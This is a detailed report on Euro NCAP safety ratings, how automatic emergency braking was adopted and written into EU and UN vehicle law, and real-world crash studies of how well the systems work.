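| Stars | Adults | Children | Pedestrians and cyclists | Safety Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Four | 70% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Three | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
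| Two | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| One | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Euro NCAP also calculated a weighted average, but used it only to choose the best car in each class. A manufacturer therefore could not make up for missing electronics with a stronger body.

Two electric cars tested in 2021 illustrate the effect. The Dacia Spring scored 32 percent for Safety Assist and the Renault Zoe 14 percent, according to Euro NCAP's *The year in numbers 2021* (2022). Those scores limited the Spring to one star and the Zoe to none, however well they did in other areas. In 2016, ETSC had listed the Zoe among small cars with five stars. Renault had updated the car since then, so the two ratings don't describe identical vehicles, but the requirements had also become much stricter.

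### How the thresholds were set

Euro NCAP's Ratings Group drew up the requirements for 2020 to 2023 in its 2018 review. The group's twelve members came from Euro NCAP's staff, government bodies, test laboratories, motoring clubs and Thatcham, and none came from a carmaker. The group set the threshold for each star level using the test results of recently rated cars and projections of how later cars would perform. It allocated points to new tests according to their likely safety benefit, how well it expected the systems to perform and the limitations of the test equipment.

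Basing the requirements on results from recent cars keeps them achievable, since some manufacturers have already come close to meeting them. It also makes the standard partly relative to the industry's progress. If the whole industry improves slowly, those results will support only a modest increase in the requirements, even if road deaths would justify a larger one.

Of the five-star minimums, only the one for pedestrians and cyclists rose, from 60 percent in 2018–19 to 70 percent in 2020–21. Five stars became harder to earn mostly because Euro NCAP gave emergency braking a larger share of the available points. The next table shows the best Safety Assist score a car could get without car-to-car emergency braking, assuming full marks for everything else in that area.

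| Rating years | Points for car-to-car emergency braking | Best score without it | Most stars possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 3 of 13 | 77% | Five |
| 2020–21 | 6 of 16 | 62.5% | Four |
| 2022–23 (planned) | 9 of 18 | 50% | Three |

This matches the group's stated aim of reserving four and five stars for well-equipped cars with emergency braking. "Practically impossible" was a fair description even in 2018, when a car without emergency braking needed 91 percent of the remaining Safety Assist points and 89 percent of the remaining points for adult protection, a category that then included low-speed braking.

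The change was just as sharp for pedestrian and cyclist protection. The average new model in 2017 scored 26.8 of 36 points in the head and leg impact tests. To reach the five-star minimum, a car with that score needed 2 of the 12 points for emergency braking under the 2018 rules, but 11 of 18 under the 2020 rules. Manufacturers who read the review in June 2018 had 18 months to improve their cars enough to earn the nine extra points.

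Thresholds have a known drawback, which Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) describe in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, a study of American crash ratings. A manufacturer just below a threshold has a strong reason to improve its car, but one that has passed it gains nothing from improving further. If the threshold is far out of reach, a manufacturer may give up. Their simulations suggest that a continuous score would save about 1,850 lives a year in the United States by leading buyers to choose different cars.

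Euro NCAP raises its requirements every few years, which gives manufacturers above the threshold a reason to keep improving. It also publishes the percentage for each area, so buyers can see differences between five-star cars, although advertisements usually mention only the stars. Rising requirements don't motivate a manufacturer that has given up on good ratings, and may make giving up more likely. Renault and its budget brand Dacia accounted for every car with two stars or fewer in 2021, and the success of the Dacia Sandero suggests that the low ratings were not a commercial mistake.

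### How quickly emergency braking spread

Emergency braking went from rare to nearly universal on newly tested cars in seven years. The 2019 figures come from Euro NCAP's *The year in numbers 2019* (2020). The table counts cars with the system as standard, except in 2012, when it also counts cars that offered it as an option.

| Year | Cars counted | Braking for cars | Braking for pedestrians | Braking for cyclists |
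|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | All cars on sale in Europe | 21% | – | – |
| 2017 | 51 new models tested | 73% | 61% | – |
| 2019 | 55 cars rated | 91% | 85% | 80% |

Braking for cyclists was standard on 80 percent of rated cars only a year after Euro NCAP began testing it. This may be partly because cyclist braking can often use the same camera and radar as pedestrian braking, so much of the extra work is in the software.

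However, the cars Euro NCAP tests are not typical of all cars on sale. Thatcham Research (2018) reported that 54 percent of the cars Euro NCAP tested in 2017 had emergency braking as standard, compared with 30 percent of the cars on sale in the United Kingdom. Euro NCAP gave a higher figure, 73 percent, probably because it divided the same 37 cars by the 51 new models instead of by all 69 ratings published that year.

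The ratings explain at most part of the gap between 54 and 30 percent. Euro NCAP mostly tests the newest models, which would have had more modern equipment anyway, while dealers also sell designs that are several years old. In 2017, 75 percent of the new models that Euro NCAP rated got five stars, compared with only 15 percent of the facelifted and older ones.

The same delay affects the cars people buy. About half of the 27.2 million cars sold between January 2018 and October 2019 were models that Euro NCAP had rated before 2016, and some of these did not have emergency braking as standard. The 91 percent fitment rate among cars rated in 2019 therefore overstates the share of that year's buyers who got the system.

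### Other reasons to fit emergency braking

Sensors were getting cheaper over the same period. By 2017 buyers could add emergency braking to some Fords and Volkswagens for as little as £200, according to ETSC's *Fitting safety as standard* (2017). Falling prices can't be the whole explanation, because a manufacturer can offer a cheap system as an option without making it standard. Thatcham found that emergency braking was standard on only 7 percent of Ford's British range in 2017. The ratings may also have helped lower prices, since suppliers can spread development costs over more units once a system becomes standard.

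Manufacturers could also see legislation coming. ETSC wrote in March 2016 that the European Union was about to revise its vehicle safety rules, and the European Commission proposed compulsory emergency braking in May 2018. Euro NCAP linked safety improvements to the coming regulation in January 2020, when it titled its press release on the 2019 results "Car Industry Fast-Tracks Safety as New Regulation Looms". Much of the increase from 73 to 91 percent between 2017 and 2019 may therefore have been due to the expected legislation.

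The earlier increase is harder to explain that way. Manufacturers must have settled much of the design of the models tested in 2017 before the Commission published its proposal, and in some cases before ETSC's report, but they had known since 2012 that star ratings would depend on emergency braking. The ratings therefore fit the timing better than the law does, but so do falling prices and competition from brands such as Volvo that had introduced the technology early.

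Comparisons between regions support the view that manufacturers respond to outside pressure. When Latin NCAP began testing in 2010, many cars did badly in frontal crash tests, even though their makers routinely earned five stars in Europe and so knew how to build safer cars. But Latin America also had weaker laws and poorer buyers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of ratings either.

The ratings probably brought emergency braking into ordinary cars sooner, but these figures don't show by how many years. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar markets with the same prices and laws but different ratings.

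### Are voluntary ratings enough?

ETSC argued in 2017 that published ratings were not enough, because manufacturers could still sell cars that would earn no stars. Euro NCAP did not test every model, and cars of the same model could have different safety equipment. ETSC concluded that only regulation would spread the benefits equally, and called for all new types of vehicle from 2020 to have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists.

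The benefits have been uneven. A 2009 assessment cited in ETSC's *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?* (2016) found that new cars sold in Central and Eastern Europe had markedly lower average ratings than those sold in the West. ETSC also found that cars generally scored worse for protecting pedestrians than for protecting occupants. One would expect this weakness in a system that relies on buyers, because pedestrians have no say in which cars buyers choose.

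Coverage has also fallen since ETSC made its case. About 90 percent of the cars sold in 2022 had a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Year in Numbers 2022*. By van Ratingen's figures, 78 percent of cars newly registered in the third quarter of 2025 had one, and another 16 percent had ratings more than six years old.

Ratings move faster than the law. The European Commission describes legislation as a "long-discussed minimum" and says that Euro NCAP aims to get manufacturers to exceed it quickly. Emergency braking counted towards Euro NCAP's star ratings within two years of the organisation's announcement, eight years before the law began to require it. The European Transport Safety Council has complained that electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, took twenty years to become compulsory.

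Ratings work on manufacturers that want five stars, and for them a legal minimum would come late and require less. A manufacturer that can sell 200,000 two-star cars a year has little reason to make them safer unless the law requires it. An authority deciding whether to allow automated cars on the road has to plan for both kinds of manufacturer.

Euro NCAP accepts that the 2019 General Safety Regulation allowed type approval to catch up. However, it argues that manufacturers can already offer systems that go beyond the regulation, and that voluntary standards will speed the adoption of these systems.

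## How the tests fed into European vehicle law

The European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation, in November 2019. By then, emergency braking had counted towards Euro NCAP's stars for almost six years. The regulation makes emergency braking compulsory in new cars and vans. A separate technical rule, UN Regulation No. 152, defines how well the system must perform and how to test it. Euro NCAP could therefore have influenced the decision to require emergency braking, the design of the legal test, or both.

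### What a law would add to voluntary fitting

The European Commission ordered three studies from TRL, a British transport research company. In 2015 TRL screened more than 50 possible safety measures, and in 2017 it examined a shortlist of 24. The third study, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of Policy Options for the mandatory implementation of different sets* (Seidl, Khatry and colleagues, 2018), compared three packages of measures over 2021 to 2037.

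For each measure, the model multiplied the casualties in the crashes it could affect by its estimated effectiveness, converted the result into money, and compared it with the cost of the equipment. In rear-end collisions, emergency braking was assumed to prevent 19 percent of deaths and turn another 19 percent into serious injuries. For pedestrians hit by the front of a car, both figures were 24.4 percent, and for cyclists 27.5 percent. Because several measures could prevent the same death, the model removed the casualties prevented by one measure before applying the next.

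These results are for passenger cars. The figures for deaths prevented cover each whole package, which also included other measures, such as lane keeping.

| Package | Emergency braking for | Cost per car | Deaths prevented | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Vehicles | €201 | 13,785 | 2.95 |
| Second | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | €360 | 20,081 | 2.14 |
| Third | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | €516 | 21,337 | 1.39 |

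The second package cost €159 more per car than the first and prevented about 6,300 more deaths. The third cost another €156 per car and prevented only about 1,250 more. It added distraction warnings and reversing cameras. Both are in the final law, so the Union chose the most ambitious package even though the second was better value.

Manufacturers were already fitting many of these systems, so TRL counted only the costs and benefits that a law would add. It assumed that voluntary fitting of each measure would level off at 0, 40 or 80 percent of new cars. Where data were lacking, its experts considered the pressures on the industry, including whether Euro NCAP was likely to reward the measure. TRL assumed 80 percent for all forms of emergency braking.

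Euro NCAP's influence thus lowered the estimated benefit of a law. In the model, 80 of every 100 new cars would eventually have had emergency braking without a law, so the law's effect was limited to the other 20, plus any cars that got it sooner. If only 40 would have had it without a law, the effect would have covered the other 60. The estimated number of lives saved would then roughly triple, but the ratio of benefits to costs would change little, because both grow with the number of extra cars.

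The assumed ceilings on voluntary fitting were rough guesses. In the Commission's central projection, road deaths would fall by 9 percent between 2016 and 2030 without a new law. They would fall by 6 percent if voluntary fitting reached only half the assumed levels.

Ratings also made a law easier to pass. The Commission built its first package from systems that manufacturers already fitted to between 5 and 90 percent of new cars, and a system that Euro NCAP had rewarded for years was more likely to meet that condition. The Commission set the introduction dates according to how ready each technology was. It also considered a voluntary industry commitment but rejected it, partly because an earlier attempt to get softer bonnets and bumpers that way had failed in 2001.

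### What became compulsory, and when

The General Safety Regulation requires emergency braking in two phases. The first covers vehicles and obstacles ahead, and the second adds pedestrians and cyclists. Each phase applies first to new types, meaning models that a manufacturer submits for approval after the starting date, and two years later to every new car, including models approved earlier.

| Emergency braking for | Counts towards the stars from | Compulsory for new types | Compulsory for all new cars |
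|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles ahead | 2014 | July 2022 | July 2024 |
| Pedestrians | 2016 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Cyclists | 2018 | July 2024 | July 2026 |

All new cars therefore had automatic braking for vehicles and for pedestrians ten years after Euro NCAP began to reward each feature, and automatic braking for cyclists after eight years. In the packages that TRL analysed, each phase started about ten months earlier.

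The order of events doesn't prove that the rating caused the law. The EU had already made emergency braking compulsory in new lorries and coaches from November 2015, although Euro NCAP gives those vehicles no stars, so lawmakers were willing to require the technology without a consumer rating. For cars, the rating most plausibly contributed a large number of working systems and a set of tests for them.

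### Euro NCAP's results in the drafting room

An informal group of governments and industry, co-chaired by Japan and the European Commission, developed UN Regulation No. 152. Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals under it. It defines what an emergency braking system must do if a car has one, but each country or the Union decides whether cars must have it.

The group received a steady supply of Euro NCAP material, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*, an online index of the drafting papers, shows. The main items were these:

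| Date | Submitted by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Thatcham | Emergency braking at Thatcham and in Euro NCAP |
| May 2018 | TNO | Summary of its project on cyclist tests |
| November 2018 | German ministry | Euro NCAP results for 2017 and 2018 and their consequences for the group |
| November 2018 | Carmakers and suppliers | Summary of Euro NCAP |
| May 2019 | Euro NCAP and the Commission | Data on how well cars avoided pedestrians |
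| July 2019 | TRL | Share of cars likely to pass the pedestrian test |
| November 2019 | TRL | Share of cars likely to pass Euro NCAP's proposed cyclist tests |
| December 2019 | Suppliers | Euro NCAP results for crossing cyclists, 2018–19 |

Such figures were useful to the drafters because a legal minimum changes little if nearly every car on sale already passes it, and manufacturers need years of notice if most cars fail. TRL's *AEBS* (2019) related its estimate for the pedestrian test directly to the General Safety Regulation, so the Union's plans and the UN draft were already linked.

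The effect of any one paper is harder to establish. The German ministry's paper is dated 13 November 2018, and the group's full draft followed nine days later. Euro NCAP's pedestrian data are dated 16 May 2019, and by 13 June the group had a draft of the first amendments. These dates are equally consistent with the group raising its demands after it saw what cars could do and with it having planned a second, stricter stage from the start.

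One draft of the pedestrian test does mention Euro NCAP. It appears in Law Insider's *Warning and Activation Test*, a collection of clauses from legal documents, with a note from the group's third session. The note names Euro NCAP and its Japanese counterpart "for the time being as it is the only one available". The note could refer to the whole procedure or only to the dummy, but either way the drafters started from consumer testing.

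The finished rule supports this. Several details match those in Euro NCAP's protocols:

- The run begins at least four seconds before the predicted impact.
- The manufacturer may ask for up to 100 km of ordinary driving beforehand to set up the sensors.
- The slower car ahead travels at 20 km/h, and the pedestrian walks at 5 km/h.
- Nobody tests while driving towards or away from a low sun.

So many shared details are unlikely to be a coincidence, although the drafters may have taken some from the Japanese programme or from the research projects that Euro NCAP had drawn on.

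The soft car target entered the law in a similar way. The original UN rule let laboratories use either a real saloon or a soft target that met an ISO standard for targets representing the rear of a car. The current version refers instead to ISO's 2021 standard for targets representing a whole car, which covers the kind that Euro NCAP adopted in 2018.

### Where the legal speed limits may have come from

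The most important numbers in the rule, the highest speeds at which a car may still hit the target, show less sign of Euro NCAP's influence. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h must not touch it. A car approaching at 50 km/h may hit it at up to 25 km/h, and one approaching at 60 km/h at up to 35 km/h.

These limits can be converted into the latest moment at which the car may start to brake. If v is the approach speed, w the permitted impact speed and a the deceleration, full braking must begin at least t seconds before the predicted impact, where

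t = (v² − w²) / 2av

With a deceleration of 9 m/s² and a lightly loaded car, the limits give these times:

| Approach speed | Permitted impact speed | Latest start of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 42 km/h | 0 km/h | 0.65 s |
| 45 km/h | 15 km/h | 0.62 s |
| 50 km/h | 25 km/h | 0.58 s |
| 55 km/h | 30 km/h | 0.60 s |
| 60 km/h | 35 km/h | 0.61 s |

The time stays close to 0.6 seconds throughout, as one would expect if the drafters had reasoned from steering. A driver needs about the same time to swerve a fixed distance sideways at any of these speeds, so the last moment when steering can prevent the crash comes roughly the same number of seconds before impact. Until then, an automatic stop might interfere with a driver who is about to steer clear.

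The drafting papers support this reading. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in May 2018 the German Federal Highway Research Institute submitted a study of the "last point to steer" for various cars and speeds, and the British transport department submitted its position on the same concept. Euro NCAP's results may have reassured the group that cars could meet the limits, but the pattern of the limits suggests they were based on a theory about drivers.

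### The legal test beside the Euro NCAP test

The original version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) took effect in January 2020. The current version, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces, is stricter about pedestrians and also covers cyclists. The table compares both versions' limits for passenger cars with the tests Euro NCAP used for its 2020 ratings.

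| | UN rule, 2020 | UN rule, current | Euro NCAP, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios with cars** | Stationary car; car moving at 20 km/h | Same | Also a braking car and a turn across oncoming traffic |
| **Speeds, stationary car** | 20, 42 and 60 km/h | 20, 40 or 42, and 60 km/h | 10–50 km/h for automatic braking |
| **Speeds, moving car** | 30 and 60 km/h | Same | 30–80 km/h |
| **Permitted impact, stationary car** | None up to 40 km/h; 35 km/h from 60 | Same | No limit; points fall as impact speed rises |
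| **Scenarios with pedestrians** | Child crosses in full view | Same | Adults cross; child runs out from behind parked cars; car turns or reverses |
| **Speeds, pedestrian crossing** | 20, 30 and 60 km/h | 20, 40 or 42, and 60 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| **Permitted impact, pedestrian** | None up to 30 km/h; 45 km/h from 60 | None up to 40 km/h; 35 km/h from 60 | No limit |
| **Cyclists** | No test | Cyclist crosses at 15 km/h | Cyclist crosses or rides ahead |
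| **Impact locations** | Centre only | Centre only | Cars at 50–100% overlap; pedestrians at 25, 50 and 75% |
| **Lighting** | At least 1,000 lux for cars, 2,000 for pedestrians | Same, and 2,000 for cyclists | Daylight, and street lamps for some pedestrian tests |
| **Repeat runs** | None required | Every test twice | Random checks of the maker's predictions |

Where the current rule gives two speeds, the lower is for a fully loaded car. Vans have slightly looser limits. The laboratory may also test other speeds within the range if it sees good reason to.

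In most respects the legal test is easier than Euro NCAP's. The pedestrian always crosses in daylight and in full view, on course to be hit by the middle of the car. The law also omits the nearside test that depends most on predicting whether someone will step off the kerb.

Between the two versions, the pedestrian limits went from less demanding than Euro NCAP's 2016 scoring to more demanding. A car that just met the original limits slowed by 15 km/h from any speed of 35 km/h or more. Euro NCAP's 2016 scoring required a reduction of 20 km/h at speeds above 40 km/h, so the car would have earned no points at those speeds. A car that just meets the current limits slows by 25 to 30 km/h, which would have earned full points.

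For cars, the gap between the legal test and Euro NCAP's is still wide. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h and hits it at 25 km/h passes the legal test but gets only half the points on Euro NCAP's 2023 scale.

The law is stricter in a few ways. It requires automatic braking for a stationary car at an approach speed of 60 km/h, whereas the Euro NCAP test went up to only 50 km/h. Laboratories must test the car both at its maximum permitted weight and with a light load, while Euro NCAP adds 200 kg. The manufacturer must also show that the system avoids braking in listed situations where there is no danger. Euro NCAP's track runs did not measure unnecessary braking. If the driver can switch the system off, doing so must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on at the next start.

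These limits were not a formality for cars already on sale. When testers in Canada tried 43 cars against the UN requirements, many struggled.

### What happens outside the test conditions

The impact limits apply only on a flat, straight, dry road, in good light, with a single clearly visible target. According to the rule, systems can't perform as well everywhere. Outside those conditions, the system must not switch off or change its behaviour unreasonably, but the rule sets no limit on impact speed.

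The requirement rules out systems that switch themselves off in poor light, as early camera systems did. However, a car could still meet it with a system that stays on at night but brakes too late to help. The manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance, mostly with documents, and the laboratory may run its own tests if it considers them justified. An approval therefore gives firm evidence about a narrow set of conditions and much weaker evidence about the rest.

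### How reliable a passing car must be

In September 2019, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations gave a presentation on repeating unsuccessful test runs. By December, the drafting group had a proposal on robustness. The original rule had no provision for repeat runs, but the current one does. This change matches the industry's request, which has no visible connection with Euro NCAP.

The laboratory now performs each test twice. If the car fails one run, the laboratory may repeat that test once, and the car must pass two of the three runs. The car may fail no more than 10 percent of the runs with other cars, 10 percent of those with pedestrians and 20 percent of those with cyclists. The manufacturer and the laboratory must find the cause of every failure.

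The rule checks consistency better than a single run would, but the samples are small. The pedestrian part has six tests (three speeds at two loads), each planned to run twice, and the 10 percent limit allows one failure. If a car has a 90 percent chance of success in every run, the chance of no failures in the 12 planned runs is 0.9¹², or 28 percent. The chance of exactly one failure, followed by a successful repeat run, is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹², or 34 percent. A car that fails one run in ten would therefore pass 62 percent of the time, and a car that fails one in twenty would pass 86 percent of the time.

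Manufacturers may use computer simulation in place of some of the car and pedestrian tests, if they first validate the simulation. They must still carry out at least 30 percent of the required tests on a track, including at least one of each kind. The drafters called this share a first step and expected to lower it. Simulation makes it easy to cover many more cases, but under this rule it only replaces runs that the laboratory would otherwise have made.

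### The dispute over cyclists

The carmakers' association, OICA, objected to the cyclist test in September 2020. Its representative argued that the draft covered lower speeds than existing cars could handle, even cars that met the corresponding consumer tests. Covering those speeds would require manufacturers to widen the sensors' field of view on cars already equipped with such systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020).

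A slower car needs a wider view to detect a crossing cyclist. If a car and a bicycle are moving at right angles and at steady speeds, and would reach the same point at the same time, the bicycle stays at a constant angle from the car's direction of travel. The tangent of that angle is the bicycle's speed divided by the car's. For a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, the angle is 14 degrees when the car is travelling at 60 km/h, 21 degrees at 40 km/h and 37 degrees at 20 km/h. A front sensor that covered 25 degrees to each side would not detect the cyclist if the car were travelling below about 32 km/h.

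A car whose sensor has a narrow field of view could still do well in a consumer rating, because it would lose only the points for the lowest speeds. A manufacturer could reasonably decide that a wider sensor was not worth the money. It could not make that choice if the law required the car to pass a test at 20 km/h.

OICA's objection is therefore evidence that consumer tests had shaped the hardware, and that the hardware had a gap at low speeds. The gap matters because cars typically move slowly at junctions, where they often cross paths with bicycles. But OICA had an interest in getting more time, and it objected to the cost of changing existing models without disputing that slow cars hit cyclists.

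The drafting group proposed introducing the cyclist test in one step, while OICA proposed two, with transitional rules for specific cases. The UN working party on automated vehicles forwarded both options to its parent body for a decision in November 2020. The version of the rule that includes cyclists took effect in September 2021. It requires the system to work from 20 km/h, and at that speed the car must avoid the cyclist completely.

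### Speed assistance and driver monitoring

The rating for speed assistance came 13 years before the law. Yet Seidl and colleagues assumed that without a law no manufacturer would fit the version under consideration, which would give the driver feedback when the car exceeded the limit. They evidently did not expect Euro NCAP's points to be enough of an incentive. A possible reason is that many drivers do not want a system that corrects their speed, whereas few object to one that prevents a crash.

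Driver monitoring has a more mixed history. Seidl and colleagues dated drowsiness detection to 2011, when Euro NCAP recognised systems such as Ford's Driver Alert, 11 years before the law required it in 2022. They expected voluntary fitting to reach only 40 percent.

For distraction warnings, neither the rating nor the law clearly came first. In 2018 TRL found no suitable system on the market and did not expect manufacturers to fit one voluntarily. The EU still decided in 2019 to require the warnings in new vehicle types from July 2024 and in all new cars from July 2026. When Euro NCAP launched its assisted driving grades in 2020, it was still developing its tests for direct driver monitoring. Legislators can therefore require a technology before consumer tests have proved it, but they then have to write performance requirements without years of published results.

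The law has also influenced the ratings. When Euro NCAP's Ratings Group planned the star requirements in 2018, it set no detailed numbers for 2024 and 2025. Euro NCAP gave the coming revision of the General Safety Regulation as one reason, along with uncertainty about communication between vehicles and a planned move towards assessment based more on scenarios.

### The revision due in 2028

In September 2025, Germany proposed improvements to the braking rules, based on work by its Federal Highway Research Institute. These included braking for pedestrians at night, and several delegations responded positively, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025). Germany and Japan then proposed a new drafting group, which first met on 22 April 2026.

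The group has until September 2028 to deliver a complete revised text. Under the terms of reference in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026), it will draft requirements covering pedestrians at night. It will also examine whether cars should avoid collisions at higher speeds and at more impact points, and whether the rule can do more to prevent false braking. The group covers cars and light vans but not heavy vehicles. Its chairs have asked every participating country for crash data, and Finland has already sent an analysis of fatal crashes.

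Euro NCAP has run pedestrian tests with off-centre impact points since 2016, and its 2019 protocol included tests under street lamps. If the group keeps to its schedule, the legal text will be ready 12 years after the off-centre tests began and about nine years after the 2019 protocol. Countries will then need time to adopt it, and manufacturers will need time to comply. In its papers, the group justifies the work with crash data and German research, so the overlap with Euro NCAP's programme doesn't show that the ratings prompted it. But the drafters will again have years of published results from such tests.

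Requiring systems to avoid collisions at higher speeds will reopen the question of when they may intervene. To stop from 60 km/h at 9 m/s², a car must begin full braking 0.93 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. That is about a third of a second earlier than the present limits require, and many drivers could still steer around the obstacle at that point. A stricter rule would therefore make the system act on less certain predictions, so the group has to consider false braking together with speed.

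## What crash data show about track scores

Crash records can help show whether cars with emergency braking crash less often than cars without it, and whether cars with better track scores crash less often than cars with worse ones. The first can be true without the second. If every system on the market halved rear-end crashes whatever its score, emergency braking would be a great success, but the scores would not help a buyer choose a safer car.

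There is strong evidence that emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes. The benefit looks much smaller for pedestrians and cyclists, and few studies have compared cars with different scores.

### Estimating crashes that didn't happen

Road effectiveness is the percentage by which a system reduces the crashes it is meant to prevent. It is hard to estimate because crash records don't show how far each car drives, or in what traffic. Researchers usually account for this with a method called induced exposure. They choose a type of crash that the system should not affect and use the number of those crashes as a measure of how much the cars were on the road. For emergency braking, the usual choice is being hit from behind, since a car's front sensors don't help prevent the car behind from hitting it.

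Here is an example with invented figures:

| | Ran into the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind by another vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with emergency braking | 120 | 200 |
| Cars without it | 500 | 500 |

The first column alone suggests a reduction of 76 percent. But other drivers also ran into the equipped cars less often, which suggests that fewer of these cars were in traffic. Cars without the system ran into another vehicle once for every time another vehicle ran into them, whereas cars with it did so only 0.6 times. The estimate is therefore

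effectiveness = 1 − (120/200) / (500/500) = 40%

This comparison works only if the two groups of cars are otherwise alike, and they seldom are. Equipped cars are newer on average, and different people may drive them on different roads. Researchers try to adjust for these differences statistically, which can change the result a great deal.

### Rear-end crashes

*Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (Fildes et al., 2015) found that cars with low-speed emergency braking had 38 percent fewer rear-end crashes than similar cars without it. The data came from five European countries and Australia, according to ETSC's *New study confirms real-world safety benefits of autonomous emergency braking*.

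Low-speed systems normally work only up to 30 or 50 km/h. Yet the researchers detected no difference in effectiveness between roads with speed limits up to 60 km/h and faster roads. Many rear-end crashes on fast roads may happen in slow queues, or the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Van Ratingen told ETSC that the findings "strongly support" Euro NCAP's decision to let emergency braking separate good ratings from poor ones. The findings support giving cars credit for having the system, but they provide little evidence about the points awarded for how well it performs on the track, because the study compared cars with and without emergency braking, not cars with high and low scores.

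The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share equipment data with the American road safety agency, NHTSA. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched nine manufacturers' records of 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Vehicles with emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 50 percent.

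Equipped vehicles struck another vehicle 115,248 times and were struck 364,432 times. For unequipped vehicles, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350. The ratio of striking to being struck was therefore 0.316 for equipped vehicles and 0.756 for unequipped ones, a reduction of 58 percent. Adjusting for the driver, conditions, vehicle type and model year lowered the estimate to 49 percent.

Effectiveness rose from 46 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 percent for 2021–2023, so the number of rear-end crashes that the system failed to prevent fell by 11 percent, from 54 to 48 in every 100. This trend is less certain than the overall figure because nearly all the newest vehicles have emergency braking. With few vehicles without it for comparison, PARTS had to assume that other improvements between model years continued at their earlier pace.

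The American figures don't transfer directly to Europe. Emergency braking was less effective on full-size pickups, which are much more common on American roads, and it was about 4 percent more effective for every 1,000 pounds (454 kg) less a vehicle weighed. Half the matched crashes happened in Florida or Texas. European data could show whether the figures hold there, and UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, has argued that such a comparison is now possible in Germany. Up to 28 percent of German cars had active braking systems in 2023.

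Even a large effect on one type of crash can be hard to see in national totals. Suppose that running into the car ahead accounts for a fifth of injury crashes, half the cars have emergency braking, and it prevents half of the crashes of this type that those cars would otherwise have. The total then falls by 5 percent. In Finland, the risk of an injury crash per passenger car has not fallen in ten years, according to LVK's *Study: Battery electric cars have a slightly lower crash risk than combustion engine cars* (2026). That figure covers every type of crash and every car, so emergency braking could still be working well.

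### Injuries in rear-end crashes

Emergency braking can also make a crash less severe without preventing it. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published in November, therefore estimated its effect on rear-end crashes at different levels of injury:

| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any, or none | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
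| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The increase from 49 to 55 percent would be expected if braking turned some injury crashes into crashes without injuries. The figure may be lower for serious and fatal crashes because they happen at higher speeds, at which the system can't remove enough energy. Australian researchers estimated smaller reductions with the same method. Transport for NSW, a state transport department, reports reductions of 27 percent for fatal and serious injuries and 19 percent for minor ones in the crashes most relevant to emergency braking.

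PARTS compared serious crashes with all crashes, however mild, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Comparing only the severity of crashes would have been a mistake. Suppose unequipped cars have 1,000 crashes, 100 of them serious, and equipped cars in the same traffic have 500, 50 of them serious. The system has prevented half the serious crashes, but a comparison of severity would show no benefit because one crash in ten is serious in both groups.

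### Pedestrians and cyclists

PARTS found a reduction of only 9 percent in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle (confidence interval 3 to 14 percent). The estimates for crashes with moderate or worse injuries (7.9 percent) and serious or fatal ones (10.0 percent) are similar but very imprecise.

Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) found a larger effect in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, which analysed 2,160 Swedish crashes with pedestrians and 3,374 with cyclists. Cars whose automatic braking could detect pedestrians had about 20 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians, give or take 10 percentage points. The estimate for cyclists was the same.

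That 20 percent is not adjusted for the age of the car or the driver. In the American data, adjustment reduced the figure for pedestrians and cyclists from 26 percent to 9 percent. Part of the apparent difference between the two countries may therefore be due to statistical adjustment.

The table below compares the estimates so far. Its last row comes from earlier research described in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

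| Study | Region | Crashes with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fildes and colleagues | Europe and Australia | Vehicle ahead | 38% |
| PARTS | United States | Vehicle ahead | 49% |
| PARTS | United States | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | 9% |
| Amin and colleagues | Sweden | Pedestrians | 20% |
| Amin and colleagues | Sweden | Cyclists | 20% |
| IIHS | United States | Pedestrians | 27% |

All the figures for pedestrians are far below early expectations. Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues suggested in *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* that cars with pedestrian braking might have 60 to 70 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. A predictive study that Amin and colleagues cite estimated that the risk of death would fall by 84 to 87 percent.

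It is also unclear whether the systems reduce injuries when they fail to prevent a crash. Amin and colleagues compared people hit by cars with and without emergency braking. Among pedestrians, the share of severe injuries was almost the same in both groups, about 12 percent. The researchers suggest that the system either prevented the crash or did nothing. If so, it worked in about a fifth of potential crashes, and engineers should concentrate on detection and the decision to brake.

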